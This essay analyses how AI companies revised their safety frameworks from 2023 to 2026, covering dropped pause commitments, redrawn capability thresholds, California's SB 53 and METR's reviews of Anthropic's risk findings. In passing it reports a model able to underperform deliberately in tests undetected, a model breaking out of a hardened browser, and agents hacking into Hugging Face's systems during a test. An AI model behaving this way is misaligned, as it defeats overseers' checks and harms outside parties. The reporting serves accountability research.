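Outsiders could see that the FDA had changed its position on blood pressure wristbands because both versions of its guidance were public. AI companies also publish their safety policies, and they can rewrite them without outside approval. Comparing each version with the previous one, and with the models the company was about to release, can help show whether a threshold went unused because no model reached it or because the company moved it.

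For each revision, a researcher needs to know whether it loosened or tightened the policy, whether a model was close to the threshold at the time, whether the company published a comparison with the old text, and whether it still applied the safeguards the old text required. The most suspicious case is an unannounced loosening just before a release that the old text would have delayed. If the company published the comparison and kept the safeguards, the change looks more like a correction.

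*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked individual commitments in the public safety frameworks of twelve AI developers across twelve pairs of successive versions. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved to another document. The companies also added 173 new commitments. Where a company had published an account of a revision, that account did not clearly disclose 64% of the material changes, or 30% if a vague mention of the right topic counts as disclosure. Weakened commitments went unannounced more often than strengthened ones (70% against 52%), but the gap almost disappears if vague mentions count.

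Zhu coded any change that was part strengthening and part weakening as a weakening, although leaving those changes out still gives 70%. Claude models, made by one of the companies in the study, helped with the coding, and no second person checked the results independently. Zhu also gave a dropped promise to pause the same weight as a longer gap between meetings.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy up to 2025

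In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models that it could not yet protect. It grouped the protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was a stricter set, mainly for models that could help people with modest resources make chemical or biological weapons.

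Anthropic softened the promise in October 2024 with version 2.0. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", for instance with simpler measures that gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision, where the company described "maintaining" the commitment to have adequate safeguards.

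Anthropic was more open about other changes. It admitted on its policy page that it had finished one round of tests three days late. It said the three-month interval between tests had led to rushed work, and extended it to six months. Disclosing such a short delay suggests that Anthropic was not trying to hide its lapses, but the longer interval also made the requirement easier to meet.

Version 2.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in March 2025, dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time the company built models at the level below. Anthropic said that dangerous capabilities do not develop in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. Two months later it activated ASL-3, the point at which the old commitment would have required tests for ASL-4.

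The table covers the six revisions since then.

| Version | Direction | Model near the line | Published comparison | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Looser: fewer insiders to guard against | First ASL-3 model, later that month | Redline | ASL-3 applied, with the narrower security standard |
| 3.0, 24 February 2026 | Mostly looser: pause commitment gone, public risk reports added | Claude Opus 4.6; first Mythos-class models | Essay, no redline | ASL-3 kept |
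| 3.1, 2 April 2026 | Slightly looser: stricter reading of the AI research threshold | Mythos-class models, in limited use | Redline | ASL-3 kept |
| 3.2, 29 April 2026 | Tighter: trustees may demand outside review | Mythos-class models, in limited use | Redline | ASL-3 kept |
| 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Unclear: new test for novel weapons | Mythos 5, two weeks later | Redline | ASL-3 kept |
| 3.4, 8 July 2026 | Mostly looser: narrower AI research threshold | Unclear | Redline | ASL-3 kept |

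Anthropic has published a redline, a copy of the new text with every change marked, for each of these revisions except the largest.

Version 2.2 narrowed the protection Anthropic required against theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. ASL-3 security already did not have to stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic now extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. The change did not affect which models needed ASL-3, but it made the standard easier to meet in the month Anthropic first had to meet it.

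Anthropic reasoned that its biological threat scenario involves large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's safeguards, is more likely than theft to lead to this. It also argued that few employees could steal a model. But a thief could post the weights online, giving large numbers of people an unguarded model that nobody could patch. Anthropic's plans for ASL-3, published in October 2024, had included a structured insider threat programme. The company may well still run one, but it no longer had to show that the programme would stop a sophisticated insider before declaring the standard met.

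### The dropped pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. It said the company would "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security.

Version 3.0 replaced this with two lists, one of what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do, and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the latest text, says of the recommendations in the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

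Two promises to delay remain, and both apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automating AI research. If the company has clear evidence that no rival will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make the same case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

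Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely case. They also don't cover a model that is dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons. Anthropic adds that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, thresholds had turned out to be "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the question, partly because stronger models were available by the time it finished. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, the higher safety levels might be impossible for one company to reach. A RAND report on protecting model weights described its top security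 standard as "currently not possible".

Ambiguity is a reason to redraw a threshold, but it doesn't explain removing the consequences of crossing it. The impossibility argument does, because a company that has promised something it cannot do alone must eventually break the promise, change it or stop development. Anthropic noted that it could have formally kept the promise by defining the higher safeguards to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the policy's intent. It also conceded that the situation it feared, in which it paused while less careful developers continued, "has not yet arisen".

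Models were getting close to the threshold. On 10 February, two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, but that ruling this out confidently was "becoming increasingly difficult". According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic’s race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models, its most powerful yet, that same month. Anthropic said it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". The company presents that timing as prudent, while a critic would see it as the last moment when Anthropic could drop the commitment without consequence.

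*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) cites the revision as an example of a company explaining its changes. The announcement gives reasons at length, but never uses the word "pause". Zhu counted 86 material changes in version 3.0, and Anthropic's account did not identify 27 of them even vaguely. One of those 27 was the removal of a commitment to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

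Anthropic has held models back since then. It limited its Mythos-class models to a small group of partners working on cyber defence until June 2026, when stronger safeguards were ready. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company probably lost much of a lead of several months as a result. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on 30 November.

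The scaling policy did not require the Mythos delay, since none of its thresholds concerns hacking. The delay is restraint, but it depends on what executives decide at the time, and they can end it without amending the policy. The company has also moved far from its 2023 promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the November pause, Amodei (2026) argues for slowing down but calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

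### Three revisions to two thresholds

Because "highly capable" now depends on the AI research threshold, a change to that threshold also changes when Anthropic must delay and when it must seek outside review of a heavily redacted risk report. The company has changed the threshold twice since version 3.0.

In version 3.0, the test was whether AI could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either doubling the rate at which AI improves or doubling the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified the first meaning, which is harder to reach.

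Anthropic's own example shows why. Suppose that in a normal year computing power and algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, which is an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Suppose instead that AI doubles researchers' productivity, that algorithms therefore improve twice as fast, and that computing power grows as before. Algorithms then improve ninefold and computing power threefold, so the overall gain is 27-fold, equal to one and a half years of normal progress. That would cross the threshold under the reading Anthropic rejected but fall well short under the one it chose.

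Anthropic described the changes in version 3.1 as mostly clarifications but acknowledged "some substantive changes" to this threshold. Zhu traced 61 commitments through the revision and found four weakened, one added and the rest intact. The redline marked all five changes, but Anthropic's written summaries did not properly identify two of them.

Version 3.4 settled another doubtful case in the same direction. In this case, progress would have slowed to half its usual rate, perhaps because chips were scarce, but AI researchers brought it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace from what it would have been, but the new text does not count this because the pace is no faster than before. Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace suggests the trend will continue rather than accelerate. That is a fair account of the danger it has in mind,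 but it also means that AI could be responsible for half of the company's progress without any model counting as "highly capable".

A model can still cross the threshold another way, if it can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a critic's point that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, so models are still some way from meeting this condition.

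Version 3.3 changed the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". In version 2.1, a model met the equivalent threshold if it could "substantially uplift" the weapons work of moderately resourced state programmes. A model now meets the threshold if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is the main barrier to such weapons. This means that a well-funded team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred world-leading specialists.

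A substitution threshold is harder to reach than an uplift threshold, because a model could halve a team's development time without replacing the specialist the team needs. But the team in the new test needs only millions of dollars and some recent PhDs, less than a state programme has, so the threshold covers a more common kind of attacker. Some of the difference may date from version 3.0, a rewrite of the whole policy.

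Two weeks later Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold. If the model had crossed it, Anthropic planned to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 over a wider range of uses and to make policy recommendations to governments. Neither step would have stopped the release. Version 3.0 had already removed the burdensome consequences, so Anthropic had less to gain from moving this threshold than readers might infer from the dates.

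Some recent changes tightened the policy. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4 requires the company to disclose each redaction in its public reports, though it also narrowed guaranteed access to the fully unredacted version from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

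Version 3.4 was still current in mid-November 2026. Anthropic has also updated its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals introduced with version 3.0 that it calls "not hard commitments". One goal was to build an internal method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as outside bounty hunters do. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, almost three months early, so a company can still act on a goal that isn't binding.

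### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has revised its framework less often. Its *Preparedness Framework Version 2* (2025), dated 15 April, replaced the original from December 2023. The original barred OpenAI from releasing a model that it rated above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the new version allowed the company to release a "high" risk model with sufficient safeguards.

The revision also removed persuasion from the dangers that could block a release. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. In 2024, OpenAI had rated its o1 model "medium" for persuasion, one step below the level that would have blocked release. The change resembles reclassification, because a ban on using a model for political campaigns may limit the harm but applies only after the model is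 released.

OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk or critical-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Decoder noted that OpenAI may do this only if overall risk does not increase. OpenAI judges whether that condition is met, and once one dangerous model is available, a second can always seem to add little risk. OpenAI's summary of changes included this clause but omitted the removal of a commitment to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing. Zhu found that removal only by comparing the texts.

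Outside reviewers disagreed about the rewrite. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on an online forum, said the new version corrected a "deeply confused" approach to misuse. The revision also moved long-range autonomy, a model's ability to work independently for long periods, to a list of "research categories" that do not yet meet the criteria for tracking. The forum review approved of the new list, but Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, strongly disliked putting autonomy on it because the capability was emerging rapidly.

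Google DeepMind clearly loosened its framework in version 3.0, then tightened it somewhat in version 3.1. Version 2.0 had a threshold for models that could speed up AI development, which applied if a model "can or has been used" to accelerate progress substantially, "e.g. 2x" compared with 2020–2024. In version 3.0, released in September 2025, the threshold applied only if a model "has been used" to accelerate progress substantially "from historical rates". This removed the 2x figure and excluded models that could accelerate progress substantially but had not yet done so. The company's announcement said it had "sharpened" its definitions. Version 3.0 also allowed DeepMind to consider how much risk its models added beyond the risk from competitors' models. In version 3.1, by Zhu's count, DeepMind strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six.

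Within a year, all three companies had added provisions about their rivals' behaviour to their policies. This is consistent with both Anthropic's argument that no company can realistically stop alone and the critics' argument that competition has weakened the companies' promises. Both arguments may describe the same process.

### Correction or retreat

The companies' best evidence is that some early thresholds were guesses. Anthropic's first policy required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. In version 2.0 the company turned this into a checkpoint for further testing, explaining that it had wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats. If the companies deliberately erred on the side of caution in their first drafts, later corrections would mostly loosen the thresholds, and a 75% share of weakenings would not be scandalous.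 Anthropic also applied ASL-3 when it was unsure whether a model needed it, which a company looking for excuses would not have done.

Critics can reply that the companies loosened both their thresholds and the consequences of crossing them. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode included the abandoned commitment to slow or stop in a list of complaints about Anthropic. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. But flexibility is as useful to a company that has run out of time as to one that has learned something new, and the commitment was meant to bind the company when it ran out of time.

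A threshold revision shortly before a model release is weaker evidence of avoidance than it looks. If a company releases a major model every 60 days, a revision on a random date has a 23% chance of falling in the two weeks before a release, and there is about an 80% chance that at least one of six revisions will. The short gap between version 3.3 and Mythos 5 could easily be a coincidence. A much better test would be to judge each new model against both the old and new wording. If Mythos 5 would also have fallen below the threshold in force on 25 May, the revision made no difference to the result.

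On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability, the top level of its framework, in its coming model Astra. It had not revised the framework in the previous sixteen months, so this is one case in which a company did not rewrite a threshold before it became binding.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and California's SB 53

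A company can also change what a threshold means without editing the policy. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not put in place the safeguards its own safety framework required at that rating, which were meant to stop the model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) presents both sides.

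OpenAI replied that the safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Calvin said the wording did not seem ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

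OpenAI's reading may be what its drafters meant in 2025, and internal drafts or earlier decisions could show that. Its position is weaker on the evidence about autonomy. The company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, which it had moved to the research list in April 2025, and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The safeguards thus depended on a condition for which the framework had no working threshold, and OpenAI resolved the doubt in favour of release. Anthropic had earlier faced a similar doubt and activated its stricter ASL-3 safeguards.

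The dispute matters legally because of SB 53, a California law in force since 1 January 2026. It requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for preventing catastrophic risks, meaning incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It also forbids misleading statements about compliance. Penalties can reach millions of dollars. Before 2026, a company that ignored its own policy mainly risked embarrassment. The state attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation of OpenAI, and no public ruling appears to have followed.

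SB 53 does not set any thresholds. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, described its requirements as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. If OpenAI had added the words "in conjunction with" to its framework before releasing the model, the Midas Project would have had little to allege. The law therefore penalizes companies for breaking a commitment but lets them rewrite it easily. Over time, this could make frameworks either more honest or vaguer.

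By the strict standard, Zhu found that companies left 60% of changes unannounced in three revisions made before SB 53 took effect and 67% in five made afterwards, but eight revisions are too few to show a trend. In June 2026 xAI, the developer of Grok, removed a numerical limit on how often its model could be dishonest in a test and substituted general criteria for acceptable risk. Zhu found no published explanation. Whether SB 53 required one depends on whether the revised document is xAI's framework under that law and whether the change was a "material modification", which the law does not define.

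Companies can also choose which document they use to meet their legal duties. Anthropic meets its SB 53 duties through a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so dropping the pause from its scaling policy may have had no legal effect. Calvin calls the framework weaker than the scaling policy and says it has no binding provisions on models used inside the company. The framework's changelog lists four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic has withdrawn the first three from its website, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

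## Outside checks on decisions that a threshold was not reached

Outsiders can compare policy texts to see where a company has drawn its line, but not whether a model has crossed it. They depend on the company's rule-out for that, meaning its own finding that the model is below the threshold. If the rule-out is correct, the gate had no reason to stop the model. A mistaken one has the same effect as reclassification, because a hazardous model goes ahead under a label that requires fewer protections. In 2026 METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, checked two of Anthropic's rule-outs with access to some of the private evidence behind them.

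### From tests to opinions

Staff usually begin with tests that are easier than the dangerous task. To find out whether a model could do AI research, they might ask it to make a training program run faster. A model that can't do this can't replace a researcher, so a clear failure shows that it hasn't reached the threshold. A pass is much weaker evidence that it has, because research also involves choosing problems and noticing when a result is wrong.

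A model's failure on a capability test is evidence that it is below a threshold only if the testers seriously tried to get it to succeed. In October 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its tests had lacked basic techniques, such as giving the model several attempts or letting it reason step by step, though it thought these gaps were unlikely to have made it badly underestimate a model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its GPT-6 Astra model could deliberately underperform in adversarial tests without being detected, which weakens any conclusion, based on low scores, that a threshold was not reached.

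Once models pass the tests, the company has to rely on judgement. Anthropic had reached this point by February 2026, when it released Claude Opus 4.6. *The Memo* (2026), a newsletter, quotes the model's system card, the safety document published with it, as stating that most of the automated tests "no longer provide useful evidence" for ruling out the next level of autonomy. The card also gives estimates, ranging from 30% to 700%, of how much the model raised productivity. Anthropic said its assessments had become more subjective than it would like.

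### Which way doubt falls

A policy has to specify whether safeguards become compulsory when the company cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold, or only when it finds that the model has crossed it. Suppose staff put the chance that it has crossed at 30%. The first rule requires safeguards, while the second lets the company leave them off without anyone saying anything false.

The cautious default of treating doubtful cases as over the threshold makes most sense when the safeguards cause little disruption compared with the possible harm, as with a filter that wrongly refuses a few biology questions. It is much harder to keep when it means stopping training, because every doubtful case then becomes very expensive and staff will be under pressure to dismiss their doubts.

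Once a model crossed the AI research threshold, Anthropic's policy required a written case setting out the main risks from a model with harmful goals of its own and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. A mistaken determination would therefore have done less harm than it might have without the report.

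### Sixteen employees and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report went further than that determination, arguing that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. The main evidence was a survey of 16 Anthropic staff members. METR (2026) published an outside review of this part of the report on 8 May.

The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. Eleven of the 16 participants chose the lowest answer, "Unlikely", which the form defined as a chance under 50%. Anthropic contacted the other five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been judging an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about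 the model on reflection.

METR listed nine problems across two versions of its review. It called a problem "significant" if it created meaningful uncertainty about a claim, and "critical" if it was serious enough for METR to reject the report's main conclusion. The table lists eight of the nine, taken from the original review and the updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

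| Problem | How it could mislead | METR's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest answer was "under 50%" | People who thought 1% and people who thought 45% gave the same answer | Significant |
| Staff may misjudge what AI does for their work | If most people err in the same direction, averaging does not help | Significant |
| Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no" | The result looked unanimous | Significant |
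| Anthropic ruled out only full automation | Partial automation could also speed research up dangerously | Significant |
| AI research stood in for all other fields | AI might automate another dangerous field first | Significant |
| Anthropic followed up only on answers that implied higher risk | Corrections could go in only one direction | Minor |
| The title and wording were leading | Staff may have felt nudged towards lower answers | Minor |
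| Only 16 people replied | A few unusual views could change the result | Minor |

The survey's most damaging problem is that its lowest option was "under 50%". If all 16 people had thought there was a 40% chance that the model had crossed the threshold, they would have ticked the same box as if they had all found the idea absurd. The answers could support a finding that the model had probably not crossed the threshold, but not Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low. A larger survey would not have fixed this. METR suggested adding an option such as "under 1%" or letting people write any percentage. The rule of three doesn't apply to the survey either, because 16 opinions about one model are not 16 independent checks.

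The follow-up could have biased the result even if everyone was honest. If two people misread the question and answered too high, and two others misread it and answered too low, contacting only the people with high answers would correct the first two mistakes and leave the other two. METR rated this problem as minor because it saw no sign of strong pressure on the five people Anthropic contacted, although it had only Anthropic's summaries of those conversations. A company that finds that several people misunderstood its question does need to ask them again, but Anthropic should also have asked some of the eleven it didn't contact.

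One of the five never directly answered the question, even after follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". An accurate summary would have been that, after follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. This correction barely changes the balance of opinion, but a reader would remember the word "none", and only someone with access to the company's correspondence could have found the mistake. METR dropped the point from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the report.

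The form was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", and a note at the top described staff's answers as a main input in deciding whether to rule that level in or out. The key question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought it reasonable to mention the survey's purpose but wanted more neutral wording.

METR had reason to distrust self-reports because of a randomised trial it published in 2025. Experienced programmers in the trial believed AI tools had made them about 20% faster, but the tools had slowed them by 19%. The trial shows that skilled people can be wrong even about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, although the tools it tested are long out of date and today's models may well save the same programmers a great deal of time. The Anthropic staff had a harder task, because they had used the model only briefly and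 had to guess what it would do with better tools.

The objection about full automation later proved the most important. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, the company would still need researchers, but progress could be far faster. By the end of the year, Anthropic's own assessment of the threshold was based on this kind of acceleration.

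METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. Anthropic had also shown METR private evidence, including examples of the model's mistakes. This lowered METR's estimate of the risk, but not enough for METR to agree without outside evidence. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the original Risk Report.

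Anthropic had to decide in February, before the months of public use that now support its decision. If the model had been dangerous, people would have found out during those months. Ruling out a threshold may still have been a poor decision at the time, even if later events confirm that the model had not reached it.

Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review. It did not, and it redacted nothing, but a company with a veto can choose which reviews the public sees, much as litigants choose which disputes reach a court. METR was free to say that it was conducting the review, so outsiders could at least have noticed if it never appeared. METR wants future agreements to let the company redact a review but not block it.

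### A factor of 1.97

By the summer Anthropic had reworded the threshold. It now depended mainly on whether the company's AI was improving at twice the earlier pace, and whether automated research was plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The threshold also requires that the trend seem likely to bring still faster progress.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covered its models up to 15 July. SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic believed the threshold had not yet been met but was "less confident in this assessment" than before. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the public text put the acceleration shown by leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2".

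The private version was less reassuring. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's central estimate in it was just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

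"Less than a factor of 2" describes both 1.2 and 1.97. A reader who imagined 1.2 would have thought the threshold was comfortably distant, but such measurements are so rough that 1.97 is effectively at the threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic can fairly respond that it believed the true figure was probably lower and had said its confidence was falling. But the public version omitted the company's own view that the threshold might already have been crossed.

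METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". Zinner adds that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it. The disagreement was therefore more about how much doubt to report than about which answer was more likely.

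This check happened because Anthropic invited it. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested an outside review of the August report but had not. METR did the review as part of a larger study, published the same day, of how much AI was speeding up work at Anthropic.

### How fast is twice as fast?

For that study, from 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to internal training data and to benchmark scores for unreleased models. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small team also interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could decline individual requests.

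Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on clearly specified tasks. In the main analysis, scores on a combined index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. These estimates are too imprecise to distinguish an increase of 1.97 times from one of 2 times. Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would exaggerate the later increase.

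METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It subjectively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October, though other factors had probably played a large role at first. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

The evidence again included staff opinion. In informal polls on the company's chat system in October, employees said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, and they also measure something different from the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple model to connect the two. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so if labour and experiments matter equally, the pace of algorithmic improvement rises only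 by the square root of the speed-up in labour.

If algorithms and computing power normally contribute equally to progress, as in Anthropic's own example, and computing power grows as before, the overall pace is the average of 1 and the speed-up in algorithms. For a labour speed-up of *L*:

overall pace = (1 + √*L*) / 2

To double the overall pace, researchers would have to work nine times as fast (*L* = 9). The October polls, with *L* = 12, give a pace of about 2.2, just over the threshold. The February estimates for Opus 4.6 ran from 30% to 700%, or *L* between 1.3 and 8, which gives a pace between 1.07 and 1.9. The median estimate of 100% gives 1.2. The model assumes the staff's estimates are accurate and leaves out that ideas tend to get harder to find, which would raise the labour needed. The estimates vary too much to establish whether a company is near the threshold.

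Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the unredacted version, concluded from the published text that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Readers could not easily settle the question themselves because, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Brinsa, Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

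Publishing methods for speeding up AI research could add to the risks of faster research, so readers have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. This is an improvement, because METR kept sole control of its conclusions and was willing to embarrass the company, but readers still can't check those conclusions themselves. A second outside group with the same access could check METR's judgement without making the secrets public.

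### A threshold met in a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to go public at the time, and its next statements on the threshold appeared in its prospectus. In the first version, filed on 26 October, the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of ...".

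In the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, one day before that last filing, Anthropic said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". This is compatible with the finding in the filing, which concerns the direction of the company's research rather than a single model. The policy allows for both findings, because a doubling counts if Anthropic will "observe or expect" it. But someone who read only the system card would have concluded that the threshold had not been reached.

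The admission of past delay also weakens earlier findings that a threshold was not reached. If Anthropic recognised an acceleration only afterwards, it was for a time moving faster than it believed. Benchmark scores for a finished model reflect research done months earlier. Decisions based on expectations avoid that delay but give outsiders even less to check. Zinner points out that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Anthropic's redactions also kept METR from publishing forecasts for future models.

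In practice the determination changed little that anyone outside could see. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company said it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish more. Its policy sets out plans for this stage, including:

- recording all critical AI development activity and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models;
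- ambitious research on security;
- systematic checks of whether models have harmful goals, using adversarial tests and methods for examining their internal workings;
- reports on progress, subject to outside review.

None of these plans required Anthropic to withdraw a model or stop a training run. The policy's two remaining promises to delay depend on what rivals are doing. They also cover only "highly capable" models, and it is unclear whether any existing model qualifies because that depends on future models.

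Anthropic deserves some credit for the determination. It could have kept saying that no single model met the threshold, which it still believed, and outsiders would have had trouble proving otherwise. The admission was probably easier to make because it had few consequences for the company. Making it in a prospectus may also have helped, since a company that misleads investors there can face lawsuits.

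### Thresholds that brought stronger safeguards

Anthropic had handled doubt differently when it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, applying its stricter ASL-3 protections without having established that the model needed them. It said it had ruled out serious help towards chemical or biological weapons for every earlier model but could not do so for this one. In one of its trials, people planning a mock biological attack with Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet.

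Anthropic added filters to block such help, along with more than 100 security controls to protect Opus 4's weights, under a security standard it had narrowed eight days earlier. It said it might remove these protections if later work showed that the model fell short of the threshold. This was restraint, but it still let Anthropic release the model on schedule and sell it.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. A model reaches this level if, without human guidance, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

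While OpenAI still could not rule out that Astra met the threshold, it paused internal work with the model that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, upgraded the finding from "cannot rule out" to "meets". Astra had scored 100% on a public test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, and Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In a separate expert-led assessment, it broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer.

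OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. By then the model refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into helping with forbidden hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. An 8.5% failure rate is high for a model with these abilities, though filters and monitoring add protection and OpenAI limited access to the most advanced functions. OpenAI itself judged the safeguards sufficient.

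The threshold accounts for only part of that summer's delay. It explains the pause in insecure internal work and at least some of the other delays to Astra. OpenAI also stopped some of its largest training runs for two weeks, including some for Astra, because of an accident in which its AI agents, while taking a hacking test, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI held back certain larger runs for longer, and restarted the main one on 28 August under stricter requirements.

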